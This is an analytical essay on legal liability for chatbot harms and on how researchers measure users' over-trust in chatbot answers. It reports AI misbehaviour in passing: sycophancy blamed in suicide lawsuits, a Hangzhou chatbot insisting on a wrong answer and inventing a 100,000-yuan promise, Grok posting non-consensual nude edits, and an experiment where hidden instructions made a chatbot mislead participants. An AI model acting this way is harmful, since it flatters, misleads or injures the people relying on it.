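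Some features are easy to classify: a missing age check is a defect in the app, while a character's gloomy opinion about life is an idea. Sycophancy is much harder to classify. It comes from training, so it looks like a design choice, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge was not prepared to hold that chatbot output was protected speech under the First Amendment, and that she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. She ruled before either side had presented evidence. Tech Justice Law, which represented the boy's mother, goes too far in reading the ruling as a decision that the output is not protected.

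The judge also found it plausible that the defendants owed users a duty of care because of the foreseeable risks of human-like chatbots, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). She let claims against Google continue, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. That theory could apply to any developer whose model powers another company's chatbot. But the January 2026 settlement, which included Google, ended the case before a jury or an appeal court could test these theories. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

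### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Most of the suits over deaths and breakdowns that families attribute to ChatGPT are now in San Francisco. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped twelve of them as JCCP 5431, the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", so one judge could manage them before trial. Each family still has to prove its own claim. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Raine's father opposed it.

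In July, lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33 (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). Judge Ethan Schulman does not appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

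Courts have also split on whether social media is a product or a service. National Law Review contrasts a California judge who found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" with a federal judge who examined each feature separately and allowed some claims to proceed. Examining each feature seems more sensible for chatbots too, because a parental control or a rule for ending conversations can be badly designed whether the chatbot as a whole counts as a product or a service.

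The families could win even if a court decides that a chatbot is not a product, because negligence claims can also cover services. Negligence is harder to prove, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users.

In their petition to group the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers listed the features they regard as defects:

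- a memory that stores intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms
- heightened sycophancy
- insistence on keeping a conversation going
- constant availability

Constant availability is the weakest item, since helplines are also open all night and people don't consider that a defect. Sycophancy is a much stronger item because OpenAI itself withdrew an update over it.

A claimant may struggle to prove that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review notes that developers say nobody programmed a particular answer, and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why a model chooses one word over another. This is an obstacle if the claimant has to explain why a model wrote a particular sentence, but it matters less if the claim concerns the software around the model. For example, nobody has to understand the model's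 internal numbers to add a rule that brings in a human reviewer after the twentieth self-harm warning.

OpenAI has added safeguards since these deaths, which shows that at least some safeguards were feasible. California courts can admit later improvements as evidence in strict liability cases, but not to prove negligence, so whether the chatbot counts as a "product" may affect what the jury hears as well as what the families have to prove.

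A failure-to-warn claim depends heavily on when OpenAI learned that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI admitted this in August 2025, after Raine's death and before Bowen Wan's. Raine's parents will have a stronger claim if internal documents show that OpenAI knew much earlier. Otherwise, OpenAI can argue that it disclosed the weakness when it found it.

A related case is going ahead in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and his estate blames ChatGPT for the suicide. This case treats Soelberg as a victim, while the state case concerns his killing of Adams. OpenAI failed to get the federal case halted in favour of the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). On 13 April the judge found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle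 everything in the federal one. The ruling was procedural and doesn't indicate who will win.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service, that Section 230 protects it, and that the people who used it caused the harm. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports OpenAI's position that Raine's misuse of the platform caused his actions.

Misuse is a proper defence when a company could not reasonably have foreseen it. But teenagers often lie to get round rules, and OpenAI's terms ban bypassing safeguards, which suggests that the company did foresee it. The defence is a better argument for reducing a company's liability than for eliminating it. Courts in many American states can reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault, but a company takes a risk if it asks a jury to assign a percentage of the fault to a suicidal 16-year-old.

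The widow of one victim is suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, but her case is harder to make because the user hurt other people. Police say Phoenix Ikner killed two people and wounded six. State authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given him information about weapons and about when and where the most people would be on campus, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026).

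The plaintiff does not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause of the harm. Her lawyers argue in the complaint, quoted by CyberScoop, that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was "a substantial factor in causing the harm". They also say that ChatGPT should have alerted a human that police might need to investigate, according to Orlando Weekly.

*Family sues OpenAI saying ChatGPT aided planning of 2025 FSU shooting*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reports that OpenAI denies that it could have known the gunman's plans or had a duty to warn anyone, and says that ChatGPT gave factual answers drawn from public sources. The argument about public sources is good for any single answer, since a campus newspaper might print the busiest hour at the student union and most people who ask about it are looking for lunch. It is less convincing for a series of questions that together reveal a purpose,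 so their order and timing matter more than whether each answer was public.

The claim that OpenAI knew is difficult for a different reason. Software processed every message, but perhaps no employee read one, and courts have traditionally asked what people knew. A rule that rewarded a company for not looking would be strange, but it would be harsh to treat OpenAI as knowing everything that hundreds of millions of people type. A reasonable middle position would treat the company as knowing what a competent monitoring system would have flagged to an employee, and judge it by what that employee should then have done.

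Jane Doe's case against OpenAI over her former boyfriend's alleged stalking is easier on all three questions. She had identified him in writing, OpenAI could suspend his account, and doing so would have taken almost no effort. When the judge ordered the account to stay blocked, her lawyer remarked that the court had needed less than one business day, according to Bloomberg Law. The remark is partisan, but it fairly suggests that prevention would have taken little effort.

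Good records of a developer's efforts to prevent harm can also help it in court. In Walters v. OpenAI, the libel case that OpenAI won, the court treated the company's extensive efforts to reduce hallucinations as evidence that it had not been negligent, according to Quinn Emanuel. OpenAI's records could instead hurt it in the San Francisco cases if they confirm that its software flagged hundreds of Raine's messages and nobody acted.

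### A bot's promise in Hangzhou

A Chinese court has directly addressed whether to treat an AI chatbot as a product or a service. A user asked an AI app about a university campus, got wrong information and pointed out the mistake. The app kept responding that it was right, and eventually produced a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, along with a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. Chinese media reported the judgment in January 2026.

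The court held that a chatbot is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise. The promise also did not count as the company's own, because the company had not authorised it. The judges classed the app as a service, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault. They found that the company had warned users about errors and had taken accepted technical steps to make answers more reliable. The user had also shown no actual loss.

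Both the Hangzhou ruling and the ruling in Moffatt's case depended on fault, and both rejected the idea that a chatbot can be responsible for its own statements. Their opposite outcomes owe more to the facts than to greater leniency in China. Moffatt reasonably believed an airline's bot about the airline's own fares and paid for two flights. The Hangzhou user had already spotted the mistake, and few people would take seriously a general-purpose chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan.

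The court's reasoning differs from strict product liability, under which a company can be liable without fault. If a person in Hangzhou were seriously injured after following a chatbot's advice, that reasoning would still require proof of fault, and a careful company might owe nothing. This gives developers a reason to take care and to record it, but it leaves the injured person to bear the losses from errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

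### Suits by US states and the federal inquiry

An injured user has to connect one conversation with one injury. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer-protection law, can often avoid that problem by suing over what a company told the public. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. They also dispute its claim that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable", citing dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

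The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate investigations. Some add their own claims; for example, Montana relies partly on its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Florida had sued OpenAI first, in June. It wants a court to stop the company from presenting ChatGPT as safe and to declare ChatGPT's marketing and distribution in the state a public nuisance, according to the privacy group EPIC's summary, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also brought a consumer-protection case.

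These cases depend heavily on what OpenAI's managers knew when they made their claims. If staff had warned them the safeguards were failing, advertising the product as safe looks deceptive. OpenAI can reply that "safe" never meant free of errors and that it has published many of its models' weaknesses. That reply would be more convincing if parents had been likely to read what it published.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, had already ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The seven included Character.AI's owner, Google's parent company, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The commission can issue such orders without suspecting a company of breaking the law, so receiving one is not evidence of wrongdoing. The answers could still be useful, because they should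 show what each company had measured and when.

### The person who asks

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women, and some of children, to make them appear nearly naked. Grok posted the results in public replies. After an outcry, X blamed the users. Its safety team wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

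A serious argument supports that position. The user picks the victim, knows she hasn't agreed and intends the result. The software can't tell whether a photograph shows the user, a consenting friend or a stranger. We don't usually blame the maker of a camera or a photo editor for what a voyeur does with it. Punishing the voyeur also puts the burden on the guilty person, whereas restricting the tool affects every user, including the great majority who only want to remove a stranger from a holiday picture.

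The argument shows that such users are to blame, but others may be too. Two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, as when one man asks for a forged passport and another makes it.

Grok also differs from a camera on each of the three questions. X's systems received every request and X could change Grok at any time, whereas a camera maker never learns what its customers photograph and has no control after the sale. Prevention also seems to have been practical, because within about two weeks X limited the feature to paying subscribers and then announced technical blocks on editing real people into revealing clothes. X could have tested those blocks before launch, though they would have stopped some harmless pictures.

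Punishing users afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention, because a public reply can spread in minutes. Many of the users were anonymous, and some were presumably in countries where the victim could not easily sue. For images already online, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 divides responsibility more sensibly. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

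Some of the women are suing xAI, Grok's developer. A federal judge in California has refused to pause their proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The judge's decision did not address who was responsible for the images.

X's argument holds only for users who intend the harm. Moffatt asked an honest question, and so did the man who wanted a substitute for table salt. A person in a crisis may mean every word and still be unable to take responsibility for the answer. Blaming all of them would make users responsible for errors they cannot see.

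### New legislation

The European Union's Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, even when it runs on a remote server. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of use.

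The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation. The man with bromide poisoning might therefore have had a claim if he had lived in Europe and used a newer chatbot, but Moffatt and the Munich publishers would not.

Developers will probably argue that the directive does not cover bad advice. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so the content of an e-book, for example, falls outside the rules. A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer resembles a misprint in a medical book. But the chatbot's software generated the dose, and an error that software produces while working is a more natural example of a defect than anything in a book. The courts will have to decide whether the directive covers such errors.

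The rules on sharing liability are clearer. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component can be liable as well. If a private clinic sold a health app under its own brand but built it on a model rented from a developer, an injured patient might be able to claim the full amount from either of them. The clinic and the developer would then have to settle their shares between themselves. This protects the patient well, but it is a risk for small firms that plan to put their name on somebody else's model.

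American states have passed narrower laws. Two of these laws rule out the defence that the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making. Since 2024, Utah has not let a company excuse a breach of consumer-protection law by saying that generative AI made the offending statement. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault.

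Other laws deal with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. California's law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds others for children, such as reminders to take a break at least every three hours. It also lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

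Both laws put the duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, even if that company rents the model. This is sensible for reminders and crisis procedures, which a deployer can add without changing the model. California exempts bots that only do customer service, so neither Air Canada's chatbot nor Fell Outdoor's would fall under these rules.

### A city's bot on a rented model

Suppose a city rents a model for a business helpline, and the bot tells a restaurant owner that she may keep part of her staff's tips. If she does, she still owes the money to her workers, because a mistake about the law is rarely an excuse. She may find it hard to recover anything from the city, since American cities are immune from many negligence claims. The owner could therefore end up paying even if the city is mostly to blame. The table separates the city's position before and after journalists publish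 the bot's answer, because publication alerts the city to the error.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What prevention would have cost | What seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That its models sometimes invent rules, but probably nothing about this city's law on tips | Training, and how readily the model admits that it has found no answer | A great deal to check every local rule, much less to reduce guessing in general | Some blame for the guessing, little for this answer; liability is doubtful when the only loss is money |
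| City, before publication | The law on tips, and that employers would ask about pay | The documents, the instructions, the tests and the launch date | A few days of testing with common questions | Most of the blame, though immunity may protect it from paying |
| City, after publication | The exact wrong answer | The same things, and whether to keep the bot online | Almost nothing to block the subject and link to the official rule | Clear blame for every further wrong answer about tips |
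| Restaurant owner | That the question was a legal one, but perhaps not that the answer was wrong | Whether to act on the answer | A phone call, or a few minutes with the official page | Liable to her staff; to blame only if she had reason to doubt the answer |

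## What over-trust is and how it is measured

Researchers separate what people believe about a system from what they do with it, because the same mistake can have different causes. A restaurant owner who follows a city chatbot's bad advice about tips may have believed the bot too readily, or she may have doubted it but had no time to call an official. Her staff lose the same money either way, but a warning about errors would help only if she had believed the bot.

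### Trust and reliance

The distinction comes from earlier research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They wrote that frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how well people will then perform. A company that replaced its phone line with a chatbot and told customers to check every answer might be an example.

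In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that trust "guides, but does not completely determine", because workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability also affect what people do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied too much on an automated navigation system and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

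*Over-trust* in a chatbot means believing an answer is more reliable than it is, and *under-trust* is the opposite. *Over-reliance* means acting on a wrong answer, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a right one. This definition of over-trust is slightly narrower than one based on Lee and See's account, which treats trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs. It covers only the belief, which is easier to test because researchers can compare it with how often the answers are right.

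Suppose a night porter tells a pollster that he distrusts chatbots. He still asks one about bus times, recipes and a letter from his landlord, and he acts on every answer because the alternatives are slower or closed when he is awake. The pollster would count him as a sceptic, even though his chat history would show complete reliance. He may not over-trust the chatbot, because he could know exactly how often it is wrong and still act on every answer, including the wrong ones.

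Surveys about checking have a similar weakness. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% of whom said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least sometimes. But people may remember the checks they made better than the ones they skipped, and "sometimes" could mean once a month.

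People whose general attitudes suggest over-trust can even be better at catching a machine's errors. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 19%. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

### Three measures, and one that misleads

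Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. Under-reliance has a matching formula, and the calibration gap measures over-trust:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

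calibration gap = average confidence − accuracy

Suppose a user receives 100 answers, of which 90 are right.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| All answers | 96 | 4 | 100 |

Her under-reliance is 2 ÷ 90, or about 2%, and her over-reliance is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. If she was 97% sure of the answers on average, her calibration gap is 97 − 90 = 7 percentage points, which is mild over-trust. A negative gap would mean under-trust.

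Some studies report only how often people agree with the AI. Here she agreed 96% of the time, even though she accepted four out of five wrong answers. Her agreement rate looks like good judgement because wrong answers make up only a tenth of the total. The same 96% could come from a user who accepted all 90 right answers and six wrong ones, with over-reliance of 60%, or from one who accepted 86 right answers and all ten wrong ones, with over-reliance of 100%.

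Agreement also doesn't show that the AI influenced anyone, since a person may have reached the same answer alone. For this reason, in most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, participants give their own answer first, then see the AI's and can change theirs. Researchers can then count how often people give up a correct answer for a wrong one.

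Raees and Papangelis give a second formula for over-reliance in an appendix. It divides the number of times people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one by the number of times their first answer differed from the AI's. Suppose the user in the table first disagreed with the AI on 20 questions and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on three of them. The other five AI errors she accepted don't count, because she had already made the same mistakes herself. By this formula her over-reliance is 3 ÷ 20, or 15%, although her behavior is the same. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula.

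Someone who ignores the AI completely can still score above zero on the simpler formula. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, so a person guessing at random would match a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time. On a yes-or-no question, that would rise to half.

The calibration gap is an average, so it can miss errors that cancel out. If a chatbot is right about 98% of football results and 82% of drug doses, a user who asks equally often about both and is always 90% confident has a gap of zero. But she is too doubtful about football and too confident about doses, where a mistake could injure her. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in a system's ability, and "specificity" for whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Both are probably harder to achieve with a chatbot than with an autopilot,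 because a chatbot will attempt almost any subject in the same fluent prose.

### Too much reliance or too little information?

A high share of accepted errors does not prove that someone relies on a system too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual measure does not separate two problems. People may follow the AI too often, or they may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

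A simplified version of their method separates the two for the user in the table. If she replaces every wrong answer she rejects with a right one, and every right answer she rejects with a wrong one, she finishes with 90 correct answers, the 88 she rightly accepted and the two she corrected. Accepting every answer would also have given her 90, so her scepticism did not improve her score.

If all four answers she rejected had been wrong, she would have finished with 94. If she had rejected all ten wrong answers and nothing else, she would have had 100. So she lost six points by rejecting too few answers and four by rejecting correct answers instead of wrong ones.

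Guo and colleagues compare people with the best result a rational person could reach with the same information, which may be less than a perfect score. If neither the answers nor her own knowledge helps a user tell which answers are wrong, her best policy with a system that is right 90% of the time may be to accept everything. The usual formula gives that policy an over-reliance score of 100%. Urging her to be more sceptical would mostly make her reject right answers, whereas a link to a page that settles the question could help her find the wrong ones.

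### When accepting without checking is reasonable

Learned Hand's test for carelessness also works for a user deciding whether to check an answer. If checking always finds an error, it pays when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss if the user acts on the error and C is the cost of checking.

Oumi measured a 9% error rate for Google's summaries. At that rate, a two-minute check is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than about 22 minutes. If an error would waste ten minutes, checking saves 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 minutes on average, but if it would waste ten hours, checking saves 54 minutes. Someone who accepts 100 trivial answers without checking will act on about nine errors, and each will count as over-reliance, even though not checking was sensible.

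Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds only half of them, the expected saving halves and the break-even loss doubles to about 44 minutes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who hands work to an AI and whose checks can miss errors. In the model, more effort spent checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and catching an error is worth less if redoing the work takes a lot of effort or may fail.

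Some people seem to reason roughly this way. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study based on users' own descriptions, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check an answer based on the likely consequences of an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money. This counts against the idea that over-reliance is simply a fixed flaw in human thinking.

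### What the rule leaves out

The user has to supply p, and she rarely knows it. When Kelley and colleagues asked people what else they wanted to know about AI errors, one replied, "What % of errors are found?" Even a published average is of little help with a particular question. If the true chance of error is 1%, a two-minute check is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 200 minutes. At 30%, a loss of seven minutes is enough. A user who over-trusts the chatbot will underestimate p, so she will check too little even if she applies the formula correctly.

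Many people estimate p from how an answer looks. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question about checking said they checked when a result seemed suspicious or contradicted what they knew. This works for absurd errors, such as advice to eat rocks, but works badly for errors that sound official, such as the New York chatbot's reply about tips.

An occasional check can also be worth more than the formula suggests, because it teaches the user how often the system is wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work, argues that this becomes the main benefit of checking as errors become rarer. The model measures only time, and average time saved is the wrong basis for deciding whether to check a drug dose. The paper acknowledges that errors can also cost money, embarrass people or do permanent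 damage, and suggests exploring compulsory checks on high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems.

The rule also assumes that the person who decides whether to check will bear the loss. But when a landlord asks about housing vouchers, much of the harm from a wrong answer falls on the applicant. At work, if an error wastes ten minutes of an employee's time and ten hours of his employer's, then at a 9% error rate the employee saves time on average by skipping a two-minute check that his employer would want him to make. Huang and colleagues show that such choices can make an employee's work less valuable to the employer even when AI raises the success rate and the employee has no psychological bias. Whether users owe it to other people to check is a separate question from whether checking is worthwhile for the users themselves.

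### What laboratory studies miss

Most measurements of over-reliance come from experiments that differ from ordinary chatbot use in important ways. In the maze experiments, participants usually earned $4 for about 20 minutes' work, and choosing the wrong exit did not lead to harm such as a missed diagnosis or a fine. Under the cost-benefit rule, people should check less in these experiments than they would when asking a serious question at home, because they have less to lose.

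The researchers also choose the questions, each of which needs a single right answer, and they often avoid subjects that require expertise. People who consult a chatbot at home choose their own questions, sometimes know part of the answer and usually care about the result. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, and that seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

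Errors are often artificially frequent as well. In the main maze experiment, participants who did the easier mazes saw exactly six wrong suggestions in 30. Researchers need to show people several errors to estimate the share they accept, and at a 9% error rate, a participant would need about 67 questions to see six. But people who see one wrong answer in five may become more suspicious than those who see one in eleven, so these experiments may understate over-reliance on more accurate systems. Low stakes probably cause experiments to overstate it, and nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

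Study participants have usually only just started using the tool. The maze experiments gave them a few practice rounds, while a regular user may have asked a chatbot thousands of questions. Experience could teach regular users where the chatbot fails, or a long run of good answers could lead them to stop checking its answers. One respondent in the survey by Kelley and colleagues had checked results at first but had become "more trusting" with use.

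Conversations are even harder to fit into these formulas, which assume that each answer is either right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a chatbot can give an answer that is partly right, and can influence the user gradually over many turns. For example, Bowen Wan's messages about her seizure drug show no single moment when she accepted the advice.

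Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how people's choices change during a conversation and whether they click on sources. For questions with no agreed right answer, such as career advice, they would count people as over-reliant if they relied on the chatbot and didn't get the result they wanted. This lets researchers study such questions, but results depend on luck as well as judgement. Someone who followed sound career advice and lost the job in a recession would count as over-reliant. A camper who followed a chatbot's dangerous advice to keep a stove burning in a closed tent, and woke up warm and unharmed, would count as having relied on it appropriately.

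## How far users over-trust chatbot answers

In experiments since 2023, people have accepted many wrong answers from chatbots and struggled to tell them from right ones. They have also ignored good answers, and in surveys many people say they don't trust AI. These results are compatible because someone can doubt chatbots in general and still believe a particular answer. The experiments differ so much in their questions, models and measures that no single percentage describes how far users over-trust chatbots.

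### Following a chatbot that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

The first of their three experiments involved 359 people in a university laboratory. A third of them worked on puzzles alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8%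 of its wrong ones.

People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people get these puzzles wrong without any help. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, a drop of 14.3 percentage points, although people consulted it on only 52.8% of the puzzles. If they answered the remaining puzzles as they would have without it, the drop when they consulted it was 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. So for every 100 times people consulted the faulty chatbot, they followed it about 80 times, but only about 27 times would they have answered correctly without it. In the other 53 cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

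Using the chatbot was not foolish either, because people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than those who worked alone, even though half its answers were wrong. On these figures, they would have done as well as people working alone even if the chatbot had been right on only 36% of the puzzles.

The effect on confidence is more worrying. People with access to the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, but their accuracy was only about 5 points higher.

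Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". Their experiments recorded participants' answers but not their reasoning, so some participants may have considered the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. Those participants would still have over-relied on the chatbot, but they would not have adopted its answer uncritically.

### Wrong answers look much like right ones

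People may follow bad advice because they trust chatbots too much, or because nothing in the answer reveals the error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of both. In the study, 301 people in the United States read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each was right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

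On the exam questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions the models were unsure of, so the models were right only about half the time. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have looked over-trusting in this test.

The second result does not depend on how hard the questions were on average. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, the models assigned a higher internal probability to the right one about 75 to 78% of the time. Readers, who did not see these probabilities, were more confident in the right one only about 59 to 60% of the time, and guessing would have achieved 50%.

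Trusting the model less would not have helped these readers much. When they answered the exam questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right about 39% of the time.

Medical answers can be just as hard to judge. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had a language model answer them too. Four doctors rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. In three experiments, 300 members of the public then judged a selection of answers from doctors and the model.

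On average, people rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' replies, and said they would be likely to follow the AI's advice. In one experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The study's title is slightly overstated. An answer could count as low accuracy if three of the four doctors marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate, so trusting such an answer was not always a mistake. Some of the doctors' replies also contained typing errors and unfinished sentences, which would have made almost any tidy answer look good by comparison.

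### AI search against ordinary search

Over-reliance on AI matters most if people would have found the right answer another way. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested this by asking 90 Americans to imagine that they ran a delivery service and needed a vehicle. In each of five tasks, they had to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. Half used a tool that ran on GPT-3.5, and the others used an ordinary search engine. (The split was random, so the groups may not have been exactly equal.)

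People who used the AI tool took less time, asked fewer but more complex questions, and were happier with the experience than people who used ordinary search. When the tool's information was reliable, their choices were about as accurate.

The last task always included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the tool tended to confuse its cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down. This made the roomier car look smaller. Many people using the tool relied on the wrong figure, while those using ordinary search could open a page that listed both measurements. The result is good evidence that AI can hide an error that ordinary search would expose, but it comes from one kind of mistake about one car. Also, current AI search tools look up such figures on the web, which GPT-3.5 could not do.

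Access to the web does not solve the problem by itself. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, it told some people that Venezuela has the greatest plant biodiversity in South America after Brazil, when the correct answer was Colombia. Participants could use any other source and earned an extra 10 pence per question. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

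Most people either always checked or never did. Of the participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, and 63 never opened any. Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question, and had no detectable connection with whether the chatbot was right. Opening more of these pages was not associated with more correct answers either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict.

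The experiment may understate over-reliance because the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. This rule was meant to remove people who made no effort, but it may also have removed people who use chatbots the same way at home.

### What makes an answer seem reliable

Longer answers are more convincing even when the extra words don't help. Steyvers and colleagues showed people explanations of three lengths. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the middle ones had 24 to 34 words. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People trusted the longest explanations most and the shortest least, but the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

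Clear writing may have a similar effect. Participants in the study by Shekar and colleagues found the AI answers slightly easier to understand than the doctors' replies, whether or not the AI answers were accurate. Length doesn't explain the AI answers' good ratings, since they were no longer than the doctors' replies. But the study did not vary clarity on its own, so we can't tell whether clarity caused the trust.

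The evidence on expressed certainty is stronger. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were much more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". This held for all three models. People evidently take such phrases seriously, which is sensible if the phrases are accurate.

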